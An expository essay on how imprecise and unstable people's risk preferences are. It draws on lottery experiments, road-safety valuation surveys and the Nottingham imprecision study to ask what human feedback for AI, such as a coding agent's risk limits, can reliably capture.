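# How Firm Are People's Preferences About Unfamiliar Risks? Imprecision, Practice and Interval Answers in Human Feedback for AI

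## What it means for a risk preference to be imprecise or unstable

A risk preference is a person's ranking of options that differ in what might happen and how likely each outcome is. Economists have measured such preferences in the laboratory since the early 1950s, mostly with small sums of money. AI developers now train models on people's judgements of the models' outputs, and as models begin to act by themselves, somebody has to decide how much risk a system may take on a user's behalf. Few users have thought about how much risk that should be, so it matters whether people have settled preferences about unfamiliar risks, and what a developer should do with their answers if they don't.

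A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, can either ask its user for approval before each consequential step or go ahead without asking. Going ahead saves many hours of work but carries a small chance, each year, that the agent destroys the project. This is a risk tradeoff, in which more benefit comes with a higher chance of harm. A programmer asked whether the agent should go ahead might say yes on Monday and no on Thursday, and it is not obvious what the agent's developer would learn from those answers.

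### Lotteries, certainty equivalents and price lists

The question becomes a lottery once someone states the possible outcomes and their probabilities, for instance 200 hours saved in a year against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the project. The standard theory of how to rank lotteries is expected utility. Each outcome $x_i$ has a utility $u(x_i)$, a number for how good it is, and the value of a lottery is the average of these numbers weighted by probability:

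$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

The person prefers the lottery with the higher value. For the coding agent, put the utility of a lost project at 0 and the utility of carrying on with approvals at 1. If the saved hours add $g$, going ahead without approvals has the value $(1-p)(1+g)$, which exceeds 1 whenever the yearly risk $p$ is below $g/(1+g)$. Someone who thinks the saved hours are worth a five-hundredth as much as avoiding the loss ($g = 0.002$) should accept any yearly risk below 1 in 501. So $g$ alone determines the choice at every level of risk, and the theory does not by itself explain why someone's answer would waver.

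The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as the lottery. Suppose a lottery pays £100 or nothing with equal chances, and the person's utility from an amount of money is its square root. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 10 = 5. A sure £25 also has utility 5, so the certainty equivalent is £25. This is below the average payout of £50 because the person dislikes risk.

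To find it, experimenters use a price list, a table of choices between one option and a series of rising amounts or probabilities. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) illustrates this with a table of 2,000 rows, each offering a choice between a cheeseburger and an amount of money, from $0.01 to $20.00. People take the cheeseburger in the early rows and the money in the later ones, and the row where they switch shows how much they value the cheeseburger. If the cheeseburger is replaced with a lottery, the switch gives the certainty equivalent. A table with rising probabilities instead of money finds the level of risk at which someone switches, which a developer would want to know about the coding agent.

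The experimenter then draws one row at random and gives the person whatever they chose in it. Suppose someone values the cheeseburger at $6 but claims $8. If the drawn row offers between $6 and $8, they get the cheeseburger when they would have preferred the money. The lie makes no difference on any other row, so it can only hurt them. This argument assumes monotonicity, which means that nobody picks a set of answers that does worse on some rows and better on none. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, proved that under this assumption alone, paying for one randomly chosen problem is essentially the only scheme that makes it best to answer truthfully.

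Monotonicity is a stronger assumption when the rows themselves contain lotteries. People may merge the draw of the row and the lottery inside it into one gamble, and Healy points out that monotonicity then also requires them to follow expected utility, which many people violate. Brown and Healy (2018), in *Separated Decisions*, tested the scheme with twenty rows. One option was always an even chance of $10 or $5; the other was a chance of $15 that rose by five percentage points a row. Some participants knew that only row 14 would count, while others faced the random draw. The two groups chose differently in row 14 when the rows appeared as one list, but not when the rows came in random order on separate screens. Separate screens also produced more people who switched back and forth. Brown and Healy think those inconsistencies are in the preferences themselves, and they warn that more consistent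 answers from a list don't show that the underlying preferences are consistent. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, ran an online experiment with 1,003 people and found that random payment distorted the answers to two of four decisions.

The scheme mostly can't be used for the coding agent anyway, because no survey can give respondents a year with an agent and then destroy one project in a thousand. The question has to stay hypothetical, so we need other reasons to trust the answers, such as respondents giving the same ones when asked again.

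### Why an answer wavers

At least four things can explain why the programmer said yes on Monday and no on Thursday. Two methods help to tell them apart: asking the same question again, and making one option slightly better, say by adding a few hours to the time the agent saves.

| Source | Same question again | One option slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference: the person finds the options equally good | Either answer, without a pattern | The better version wins |
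| Incomplete preference: the person has no ranking of the two | Either answer, or a habitual default | Often still no ranking |
| Choice noise: the person has a ranking, but answers scatter around it | Flips, more often when the options are close | The better version wins somewhat more often |
| Misunderstanding: the person has a different question in mind | Often the same answer, until someone explains | No reaction if the person misread the feature that improved |

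Indifference and incomplete preference are easy to confuse, because both leave a person without a favourite. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) distinguish them formally in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*. A preference is complete if, for any two options $p$ and $q$, the person finds $p$ at least as good as $q$, or $q$ at least as good as $p$, or both. The person is indifferent between two options if both hold, and the preference is incomplete if there is any pair for which neither holds.

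Philosophers separate the two with the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the two original careers are not equally good. Raz's example concerns value, but R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version about preference in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

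One way to model a person like this is to give them several utility functions instead of one. In a theory that Nielsen and Rigotti take from Robert Aumann's work of 1962, the person ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$ only when every function in a set $U$ agrees:

$$p \succsim q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad E[u(p)] \ge E[u(q)] \ \text{ for all } u \in U$$

Suppose the programmer can value the saved hours at either 1/200 or 1/2,000 of the loss of the project, and has no reason to favour either valuation. By the threshold above, any yearly risk below 1 in 201 is acceptable on the higher valuation, but only risks below 1 in 2,001 are acceptable on the lower. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable on one and not the other, so the programmer has no ranking. Now suppose the agent saves 10% more hours. If utility rises in proportion to hours, the thresholds move to about 1 in 183 and 1 in 1,819,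 and 1 in 1,000 still lies between them. The savings would have to slightly more than double before the risk became acceptable on both valuations, whereas an indifferent programmer would have accepted it after the first extra hour.

Some philosophers dispute that the small improvement argument reveals a missing ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies: a ranking may exist without our knowing it; "better" may be a vague word with borderline cases, as "bald" is; or, as Ruth Chang argues, there may be a fourth relation, "on a par", beyond better, worse and equal. If the first reply is right and people have a ranking they don't yet know, explanation and practice should help them find it, but if they have none, practice can at most lead them to make one up.

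Noise in people's choices makes the test even harder to interpret. Calford and Chakraborty cite a 1989 experiment by Colin Camerer in which people who met the same question twice gave the same answer 68.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Yet when Camerer told participants which of their choices would determine their payment and offered them the chance to change it, only two of eighty did. People may well stand by a choice they see in front of them and still fail to reproduce it from scratch. But a flip rate of about a third could mean either that people have a noisy ranking or that they have no ranking at all. Slightly improving one option doesn't cleanly separate these possibilities either, since a noisy chooser will also sometimes pass over the better option. Choices alone are probably not enough here, and studies have to let people say that they are unsure.

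Misunderstanding, by contrast, can look like firmness. Suppose an agent does a thousand tasks a year, and a respondent reads "1 in 1,000 a year" as "1 in 1,000 per task". The respondent then thinks the project has a 63% chance of being lost within a year. They refuse, refuse again a month later, and score perfectly on test-retest consistency, the agreement between one person's answers to the same question asked twice. Answers can also change because the person has only a constructed preference, one formed while answering from whatever the question makes salient.

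### Width and stability

When people may answer "not sure", a price list yields a range instead of a point. This range, called the imprecision interval, covers the amounts or probabilities over which a person says they are not sure which option they prefer. The interval's width doesn't by definition determine its stability, meaning whether the person gives the same interval on another day, though the two might be related in practice. Two invented respondents, who answer the coding-agent question twice, a month apart, show how width and stability can vary independently.

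| | Not sure between, first time | Not sure between, a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Amara | 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 |
| Tom | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 900 | 1 in 200 and 1 in 180 |

Amara's interval spans a factor of ten and is the same in both surveys. Tom's spans a factor of about 1.1 each time, but his second interval is far from his first. Anyone who saw only the first survey would call Tom more precise and set his agent's limit near 1 in 950, a risk he accepts without hesitation a month later. Amara's vaguer answer is more useful because an agent could go ahead below 1 in 5,000, ask for approval above 1 in 500, and treat the risks in between as ones where she has given no instruction.

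Without a "not sure" option, Amara has to name a single switching point. Since she has no basis for choosing one point in her interval over another, she might say 1 in 4,000 the first time and 1 in 700 the second. That looks like a nearly sixfold change of mind, even though her interval hasn't moved. A wide, stable interval can therefore produce unstable answers when people have to give a single number. Conversely, group averages can hide real changes. If Tom moves from his first interval to his second while another respondent moves the other way, their average stays the same even though both have changed completely.

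### Close calls in RLHF data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward learned from people's ratings or comparisons. It begins with people who compare, rank or rate outputs; a typical record, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), holds a prompt, the response someone preferred and the response they rejected. The developer then fits a reward model, usually a language model adapted to put out a single score, so that its scores predict those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives in two equivalent forms, one with positive strengths $p_i$ and one with unbounded scores $r_i$, where $p_i = e^{r_i}$:

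$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Finally, the developer trains the AI model itself by reinforcement learning, using those scores as the reward, so that it produces more of what people preferred.

Most such comparisons are forced choices, which don't let raters answer "not sure". If two responses differ by 0.1 in score, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better one a 52% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 3, the chance is 95%. But a single comparison records only which response was preferred, not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that Bradley-Terry models still learn strength of preference indirectly, because larger gaps produce more lopsided choices. That works when there are many judgements of the same or similar pairs,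 but it can't recover how sure one person was about one pair. It also can't show why choices split evenly. Half the raters may firmly want the agent to go ahead while the other half firmly object, or each rater may be about equally likely to choose either option. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that when raters differ, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among them.

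Forcing people to choose can also produce the wrong collective answer. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, imagines three neighbours choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees; Basel and Cora don't mind. If each must name one option, Basel and Cora may both happen to say "playground", which then wins two to one, although the trees are better for Anna and no worse for anybody. Gerasimou also ran an experiment in which 138 people could pick more than one item from menus of gift cards. When a menu had two options, people took both 16% of the time. Those who took everything got one item at random, which leaves an indifferent person no worse off, so Gerasimou reads these choices as indifference, but someone unable to rank the cards might have done the same. The gift cards were for nearby shops and restaurants, so people could easily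 lack a clear preference more often when the choice involves a risk they have never faced.

Some datasets allow ties. *RENEW* (2026), which applies preference learning to models of an environment's dynamics, describes a label of 0.5 for "equally preferred" alongside the 0 and 1 for a clear winner. This helps with indifference and answers a complaint in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that the plain Bradley-Terry model forces a strict preference, but it doesn't help with incomplete preferences. A reward model gives every response one number, which makes all responses comparable, so if two responses score the same, any improvement to one of them, however small, puts it ahead. That prediction is wrong for the programmer with two views of what the hours are worth, and more labels of the same kind would not fix it.

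## Road-safety surveys: what people will pay for a small reduction in risk

Governments deciding which road schemes to fund face a problem much like that of the coding agent's developer. A safer junction might lower each driver's yearly risk of death by a few in 100,000, but nobody sells such a reduction separately, so it has no market price. Researchers can estimate its value to people through contingent valuation, which the OECD describes as a method in which respondents state directly what they would pay, or accept in compensation, for a hypothetical change in the supply of something that has no market. The method is still used for roads. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024), in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, asked a representative sample of Swedes about eight measures to protect vulnerable road users.

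Road-safety surveys are closer to questions about AI agents than most laboratory work with money is, because they ask ordinary people about tiny changes in the chance of a serious harm that they have never had to price. The road questions are, if anything, easier, since people know what a car accident is and official statistics give the current risk, whereas a new coding agent has no such record. AI surveys will therefore probably have the same problems as road-safety surveys, and may fail even where those succeed.

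### From a small payment to the value of a life

Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, explain the arithmetic with a scheme that lowers the risk of death in the coming year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average, it prevents one death. If each person would pay £20 for the scheme, the total is £2 million, which the government then uses as the value of preventing a death.

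Behind this lies the assumption that a person's payment $v$ for a small risk reduction $r$ is roughly

$$v \approx m \times r$$

where $m$ is the rate at which the person trades wealth against risk. In the example, $m$ is £2 million. The government needs $m$ to be about the same whichever $r$ the survey happens to mention, since it will apply the figure to schemes of many sizes. Expected utility implies this as long as the payment is small compared with the person's wealth, so someone offered three times the reduction should pay nearly three times as much.

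### How wide the ranges are

Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1994), in *Imprecise Preferences and the WTP-WTA Disparity*, asked people to value changes in the risk of non-fatal road injuries. Respondents considered one sum at a time and said whether they were sure they would pay it, sure they would not, or didn't know. Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes concluded that people's preferences for safety were significantly imprecise. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, contrast this step-by-step search with their own method, which puts all the sums in one table.

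A national survey from the summer of 1991, on which Jones-Lee and Loomes also worked, gives an idea of how wide people's ranges are. *The Value of Road Safety* (O'Reilly, Hopkin and colleagues, 1992) reports that 414 people completed face-to-face interviews lasting 45 minutes on average. The interviewers described a safety feature for the respondent's car that would lower the risk of a particular injury and would have to be renewed every year. On a list of sums from £0 to "more than £500", respondents ticked those they would definitely pay, crossed those they definitely would not, and put an asterisk against the one they found hardest to decide about. Averaged over respondents and types of injury, the value of preventing one serious injury was £211,000 at the lower ends of their ranges, £391,000 at the upper ends and £273,000 at the asterisks.

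A range whose upper end is less than twice its lower end is fairly narrow for a question nobody had considered before. A transport ministry or the developer of a coding agent could work with it, but the range moved when the question changed.

### The same price for three times the safety

The 1991 survey asked two questions about the same injury, which involved one to four weeks in hospital followed by recurring pain and some permanent restrictions. One question was about lowering the yearly risk by 12 in 100,000, and the other was about lowering it by 4 in 100,000. *Embedding and Substitution in Willingness to Pay* (Morrison, 2000) reanalysed the answers and found that people would pay an average of £124.56 for the larger reduction and £103.00 for the smaller, or about 20% more for a reduction three times as large.

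Diminishing returns can't plausibly explain this. Suppose a person has £20,000 and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, so each further pound they give up matters slightly more to them. If they would pay £103 for the smaller reduction, they should pay £307 for the larger one, only £2 less than the strictly proportional amount.

The averages also hide very different kinds of answer. Some weeks later the interviewers asked 48 of the respondents only these two questions again. Morrison's counts are as follows.

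| Answer to the two questions | All 414 | The 48, first interview | The 48, second interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| More for the larger reduction | 180 | 25 | 28 |
| Same sum for both, between the limits of the list | 140 | 15 | 13 |
| More for the smaller reduction | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| £0 for both | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| "More than £500" for both | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Missing | 19 | 1 | 4 |

Answering a second time, with two questions instead of six, helped a little at most. Two people who had offered more for the smaller reduction in risk corrected themselves, but another person made that mistake for the first time. Morrison concludes that neither experience with the questions nor having fewer to answer made much difference.

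The 1991 results were similar to earlier ones. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that in a national survey of 1,103 people in 1982, more than a third gave the same non-zero sum for two different sizes of risk reduction, both for coach travel and for a car safety feature. Answers to the car question implied an average value of £2.21 million for preventing a death when the feature cut the yearly risk by 2 in 100,000, and £1.21 million when the cut was 5 in 100,000. In *Imprecise Preferences and Survey Design in Contingent Valuation*, Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1997) found answers insensitive to both the quantity and the quality of the safety on offer. They argued that the best-known guidelines for such surveys, drawn up by a panel for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, may therefore assume far too much precision and sensitivity.

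Insensitivity to the size of the risk reduction is a bigger problem than wide ranges. For example, two invented respondents say what they would pay for a reduction of 1 in 100,000 and then for one of 3 in 100,000. They answer each question with a range, from the highest amount they are sure they would pay to the lowest amount they are sure they would refuse to pay.

| | For 1 in 100,000 | For 3 in 100,000 | Implied value of preventing a death |
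|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | £20 to £60 | £20 to £60 | £2m to £6m, then £0.67m to £2m |
| Daniel | £10 to £60 | £30 to £180 | £1m to £6m both times |

Daniel is vaguer, but a ministry can follow his answers. It can fund schemes that cost less than £1 million per death prevented, reject those above £6 million, and decide the rest on other grounds. Priya's answers can't guide the ministry this way, because the choice of question in effect determines the result. Her answer to the first question implies that she is unsure about a scheme that costs £3 million per death prevented, while her answer to the second implies that she would surely refuse it. Greater precision wouldn't help. If she gave a range of £38 to £42 for both reductions, she would be surer of two values that contradict each other even more plainly.

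In the 1991 survey, one injury came up in two questions. O'Reilly and colleagues used the lower and upper ends of people's ranges to calculate how bad it was relative to death. The results averaged 0.48 to 0.93 of a death for the question about 4 in 100,000 and 0.20 to 0.38 for the question about 12 in 100,000, so the two ranges don't overlap. Respondents had reported their uncertainty about the sum in each question, which was much smaller than their uncertainty about what safety is worth to them.

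A developer who collects ranges about a coding agent could easily miss the same fault. Amara was unsure about yearly risks between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500, and gave the same range a month later. If she would give that range whether the agent saved 20 hours a year or 200, the developer could learn little about the tradeoff from her answers, and repeating the question would not reveal the problem. The developer also has to vary the benefit or the harm.

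### Why people gave the same sum

Simple confusion about probabilities does not seem to be the main cause, since O'Reilly and colleagues report that 97% of the 414 respondents answered the survey's test of risk concepts correctly. Their interviewers thought that some people had a "personal safety expenditure budget" and assigned it to any safety improvement, whatever the injury or the size of the risk reduction. The answers about severity fit that description. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that 26% of those who had ranked death as strictly worse than the permanent injury described above would pay the same amount to reduce either risk by 4 in 100,000.

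Morrison offers a more charitable explanation, that each payment combines a general amount for road safety with a specific amount for the feature on offer. The median payments were £70 for the larger reduction and £50 for the smaller. If £35 of each is general, the specific parts are £35 and £15, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, which looks far more sensible. If £40 is general, the ratio is 3 to 1. How sensitive people appear therefore depends on the size of the general part, which needs its own evidence. Morrison reports that separating the two parts within each respondent's answers removes the anomaly. But her model wouldn't justify the usual calculation, which divides the whole payment by the risk reduction even though part of the payment is for safety in general.

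### Discussion before the interview

Perhaps people need more time and explanation than an interviewer can give them at the door. In 1995 several British government departments and the safety regulator commissioned a study that offered more of both, and Beattie, Covey and colleagues (1998) published the results in *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation*. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, respondents first met in groups of five or six to discuss safety issues and learn the concepts and materials that the interviews would use. Interviewers then asked each person about two sizes of reduction in their own risk of dying on the road and about non-fatal injuries of various severities. Afterwards respondents met in groups again to comment on the pattern of answers and explain how they had reached their own. They had ample opportunity to revise their answers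 in light of the overall pattern.

Beattie and colleagues still found "extensive and persistent insensitivity" to the scale and scope of the safety improvements, and answers still depended on how the question was framed. People often offered as much for one part of a package as for the whole, and what they would pay for an improvement changed with the order of the questions. The researchers suspected that the tiny probabilities were causing the problem, so they ran a second pilot with the same three stages, in which respondents valued a local scheme that would prevent a stated number of accidents. Answers in this pilot were somewhat less sensitive to the size of the improvement than in the first.

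Everyone attended the discussions, so the study can't show whether answers would have been even worse without them. Participants also didn't experience the outcomes of their choices, as people do when they practise with paid lotteries, a method researchers have also tried before a road-safety survey. But they still got far more familiarisation than most surveys about AI could afford to provide. Those surveys are more likely to run online, and Jones-Lee and Spackman note that a 2007 internet survey about rail injuries raised serious doubts about the reliability of online answers, especially to complex questions.

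Changing the question helped more. In 1991 another 409 people had imagined being in hospital with one of the injuries and choosing between ordinary treatment and one that would either cure them completely or kill them. The risk of failure at which they found the choice hardest shows how bad they thought the injury was relative to death. Their answers differed clearly between mild and severe injuries, and the Department of Transport based its official values for non-fatal injuries on these answers alone. They implied a value of £62,000 to £93,000 for a serious injury, which again doesn't overlap with the range from the payment questions.

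People may therefore find it easier to weigh one harm against another than to put a money value on a small risk, which would favour asking them to compare a coding agent's failures with other setbacks to a project. The hospital question had drawbacks, though. When offered a cure for the permanent injury, 41% refused to accept any added risk of death. The stated risks of failure were mostly between 1 in 100 and 90 in 100, so the format's success is weak evidence of whether people can handle a risk of 1 in 1,000.

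### Paying for safety and accepting less of it

After Beattie's study, the researchers dropped direct questions about money and the risk of death. In 1997 they asked 167 people what they would pay for a certain and complete cure of a minor injury, and what compensation they would accept for suffering it. On average, people would pay £5,258 and accept £33,746; the medians were £3,000 and £10,000. Some gap is reasonable, since people can only pay out of what they have. But for small changes in risk, expected utility theory predicts almost no gap, because the same rate $m$ applies whether the risk goes up or down.

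Dubourg and colleagues concluded in a 1994 study that imprecision could explain at most part of the gap between what people will pay to reduce a risk and what they demand to accept an increase. Suppose a driver thinks a certain change in risk is worth somewhere between £40 and £90. A cautious driver would pay only £40 to avoid the risk but demand £90 to accept it. If imprecision explained the whole gap in this way, the ranges for paying and accepting should at least overlap. But the study found that the least people would accept for an increase in risk was often more than the most they would pay for an equivalent reduction. Cubitt and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Morrison that also found little evidence that imprecision explains the gap.

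Something else must explain the gap between the two answers. Morrison suggests the endowment effect, proposed by the economist Richard Thaler. People value things more once they have them, so giving up existing safety feels worse than failing to gain it. Some evidence also suggests that the two questions don't measure the same underlying value. In a representative sample of the US population, Chapman, Dean and colleagues find that what people would pay for an object is at best slightly correlated with what they would accept to give it up.

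A developer can run into the same gap in surveys that don't mention money. One survey might ask users how many hours an agent must save before they would give up approving its steps, and another might ask how many hours they would sacrifice to get approvals back. The first asks people to accept a risk in return for time, while the second asks them to give up time to avoid it. Adding a "not sure" option is unlikely to bring the answers together. The developer would do better to choose the question based on whether users currently approve the agent's steps.

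## The Nottingham experiment: letting people say "I'm not sure"

Road-safety respondents gave ranges when interviewers let them, but it is hard to tell from an interview about an unfamiliar injury whether a range reflects a real lack of preference or a wish to sound reasonable. Cubitt and colleagues studied the problem in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham. Using cash lotteries let them change one feature at a time, pay people for their choices and repeat questions. As far as they knew, no earlier study had tested whether such ranges are stable.

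### A table with three columns

Each lottery had its own price list. For a 60% chance of £35, otherwise £17, the list ran from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p, and every row had three possible answers: sure to prefer the lottery, sure to prefer the money, or not sure. The experimenters give the example of an imaginary person who is sure they prefer the lottery when the money is £23 or less, and sure they prefer the money when it is £27 or more. The amounts from £23.50 to £26.50 are this person's imprecision interval, which is £3 wide.

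The person then has to draw a line where they would switch if they had to choose. They draw it between £24 and £24.50, which gives a certainty equivalent of £24. The experimenters needed this line because they paid people for one randomly drawn row, which might be a "not sure" row. Tossing a coin to settle those rows would have given anyone who disliked the extra gamble a reason to report a narrower range. The real participants valued this lottery at £24.76 on average, compared with its average payout of £27.80, and their ranges were £3.73 wide on average.

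Eighty-two people took part, and the analysis covers the 79 whose answers made sense. There were 33 lotteries, 14 of which appeared twice, making 47 tables. That seemed too many for one person, so 40 people completed 20 tables each and the other 39 completed 27. Everyone filled in a practice table first. They then worked through one booklet, spent about 15 minutes on unrelated tasks and worked through a second booklet, which had the repeated lotteries at the end. Nobody played a lottery until everyone had finished. A session lasted about 90 minutes, and participants earned £20.09 on average.

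### What made the ranges wider

On average, 87% of participants used the "not sure" column to mark a range for a given lottery, and the figure was at least 61% for every lottery. Some people were much less sure than others. One participant's ranges had an average width of zero over a session, while another's averaged more than £9. How unsure people were had no connection with how much they disliked risk, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

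The average width grew roughly in proportion to the gap between a lottery's best and worst outcomes. Five lotteries had the same odds and the same average payout of £15.60, but different gaps. For a 40% chance of £18, otherwise £14, the average width was £1.00, which is 25% of the £4 gap. For a 40% chance of £30, otherwise £6, it was £6.55, or 27% of the £24 gap. For the three lotteries in between, it was also 25% to 27% of the gap. Lowering both outcomes by the same amount had much less effect. The average width stayed between £3.63 and £4.74 as the outcomes fell from £40 or £22 to £20 or £2.

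The odds also mattered. The figures below cover five lotteries that pay either £22.50 or nothing, and are calculated from Cubitt and colleagues' reported averages.

| Chance of £22.50 | Average width | Width as a share of the gap | Average certainty equivalent | Width as a share of the certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | £2.80 | 12% | £19.42 | 14% |
| 95% | £3.99 | 18% | £17.44 | 23% |
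| 75% | £5.40 | 24% | £12.27 | 44% |
| 25% | £4.78 | 21% | £7.03 | 68% |
| 5% | £3.94 | 18% | £4.44 | 89% |

People were surest when one outcome was nearly certain. In this and three similar series, widths were about 15% of the gap near certainty and about 25% far from it. But a range that is narrow in pounds can be wide compared with the value of the lottery. For the 5% chance, the range was nearly as wide as the certainty equivalent. No probability in the experiment was below 1%, so a coding agent's 1-in-1,000 risk is much smaller than any these people considered. If ranges keep widening relative to the lottery's value at such low probabilities, answers like Amara's, which spanned a factor of ten, may be ordinary.

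The results in the table also resemble those of the road-safety surveys, in which people would pay only a little more for three times the safety. A 25% chance of £22.50 pays five times as much on average as a 5% chance of the same amount, but participants valued it only 1.6 times as highly. They valued the 5% chance at about four times its average payout. This happened even with clear odds and real money, which surveys about AI usually won't have.

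People may also have marked about a quarter of whatever table they received, which would explain the steady 25% to 27%. Rows were always 50p apart, so the table for the £18-or-£14 lottery had 9 rows and the one for the £30-or-£6 lottery had 49. This habit can't explain everything, because all the tables for the £22.50 lotteries had 46 rows and the average width still nearly doubled between the 99% and the 75% chance. But it could explain part of the pattern, and it would be a bigger problem in a survey about AI. A lottery's table has natural ends, because nobody should value the lottery above its best outcome or below its worst, whereas the developer decides where a list of yearly risks from a coding agent ends. If Amara's list ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 instead of from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, her range might widen too. The developer can test for this by giving different respondents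 lists with different ends.

### The same question again

When people saw the 14 lotteries a second time, the average width of their ranges rose for seven and fell for the other seven. Over all 14, it changed by about 0.5%. The change was statistically significant for only one lottery, which offered a 40% chance of £30 and otherwise £6, and one such result in 14 tests is not surprising. The midpoints of the ranges didn't shift significantly for any lottery. There was no sign that having to name a switching point had made people think harder and so give a narrower range the next time.

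The experiment is better at ruling out an effect of repetition than an effect of general practice. In a regression on the individual answers, ranges were 8p wider when people had seen the lottery before, with a standard error of 19p. Repetition is therefore unlikely to have narrowed the ranges by more than about 30p, compared with a typical width of a little over £4. Ranges were 1.4p narrower for each table a person had already completed, with a standard error of 1.8p. Over 20 tables, that is compatible with anything from a narrowing of about £1 to a widening of about 40p. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that imprecision is more than a temporary feature of people's first encounters with a task. That seems right, but they could have missed a modest effect of practice.

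These results are also averages, which can hide people like Tom. The median change in width was zero for 10 of the 14 lotteries, but it could also be zero if as many people widened their ranges as narrowed them.

An experiment with more repetitions had a similar result. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people in the UK and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback. By the last round, 40% chose in line with expected utility, nearly twice as many as in the first. Participants could avoid choosing at a small expected cost, and they did so rarely and about equally often throughout. So people's choices can become more consistent within a session while they avoid choosing about as often as before.

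### Wider ranges and less repeatable prices

Each participant gave two certainty equivalents for each of the 14 repeated lotteries. For each lottery, Cubitt and colleagues calculated how much the change between the two varied from person to person, and compared this variability with the average width of the ranges people marked. Lotteries with wider ranges had more variable changes, and average width accounted for 82% of the differences in variability between lotteries (R-squared = 0.82). If people had marked their ranges carelessly, the widths should have been unrelated to how much their answers changed.

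Part of this is almost automatic, since a lottery with a large gap between its outcomes leaves more room for both wide ranges and changes of mind. The experimenters therefore also compared individual answers while adjusting for the gap, the odds and other features of the lotteries. Each extra £1 of width still went with about 11p more difference between a person's two certainty equivalents. But width and the lottery's features together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in that difference. On average, the two certainty equivalents of someone with an £8 range would be only 68p further apart than those of someone with a £2 range. Widths are therefore much better at identifying questions that produce unstable answers than at identifying people who give them.

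Cubitt and colleagues suggest using ranges to predict variability in surveys of the general public, where it is difficult to ask every question twice. A developer with 30 draft questions about an agent could ask for ranges in a pilot and rewrite the questions with the widest ones. The link between uncertainty and variable choices also appears outside lotteries. *Imprecise Preferences and Beliefs in Simple Games* reports that most players of simple games were unsure of their preferences to some degree, and that they were less sure where their choices varied more.

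The 11p is less than the 33p for each £1 of width that we would expect if people picked a new point at random from their range each time, since two random points differ by a third of the width on average. Errors in the reported widths could explain some of the gap, but people also seem to have favoured particular parts of their ranges. Their switching points were closer to the bottom of the range for the 5% chance of £22.50 and closer to the top for the 99% chance, so in both cases they leaned towards the more likely outcome. A developer who takes the middle of Amara's range may therefore miss the limit she would give if she had to choose one.

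### Does being unsure explain the violations of expected utility?

Expected utility theory has a simple implication for scaled-down risks. If someone prefers a sure £22.50 to an 80% chance of £30, they should also prefer a 25% chance of £22.50 to a 20% chance of £30. Dividing both probabilities by four divides both expected utilities by four (taking the utility of winning nothing as zero), so it can't change which is larger:

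$$u(22.5) > 0.8\,u(30) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad 0.25\,u(22.5) > 0.2\,u(30)$$

This follows from the theory's independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. In Nottingham, 79% of people valued the safer option more highly in the first comparison, but only 31% did in the second. Economists call this the common ratio effect, and many experiments have found it. They usually explain it by assuming that people have precise but unconventional preferences, for instance that they give small probabilities too much weight.

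Butler and Loomes (2011), in *Imprecision as an account of violations of independence and betweenness*, proposed that people produce such patterns because they don't know their preferences exactly. Suppose someone has to find an option exactly as good as an 80% chance of $40. The first option offered is an 80% chance of $40 with $20 otherwise, which is obviously better. The options then get worse in 50 small steps, passing through a sure $20 and ending with an 80% chance of $20, which is obviously worse. Someone who is unsure where to stop and picks the halfway point has chosen a 30% chance of $40 with $20 otherwise. This option pays $26 on average, compared with $32 for the original lottery, so the person appears cautious.

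The same person then looks for an option as good as a 20% chance of $40. The candidates now run from a 20% chance of $40 with $20 otherwise down to a 20% chance of $20, and the halfway point is a 70% chance of $20. This pays $14 on average while the original option pays $8, so the person now seems to seek risk. Their attitude to risk appears to have reversed, although they only picked the midpoint both times. *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon* (2007), an earlier paper by the same authors, used this idea to explain why people sometimes choose one lottery but put a higher price on another.

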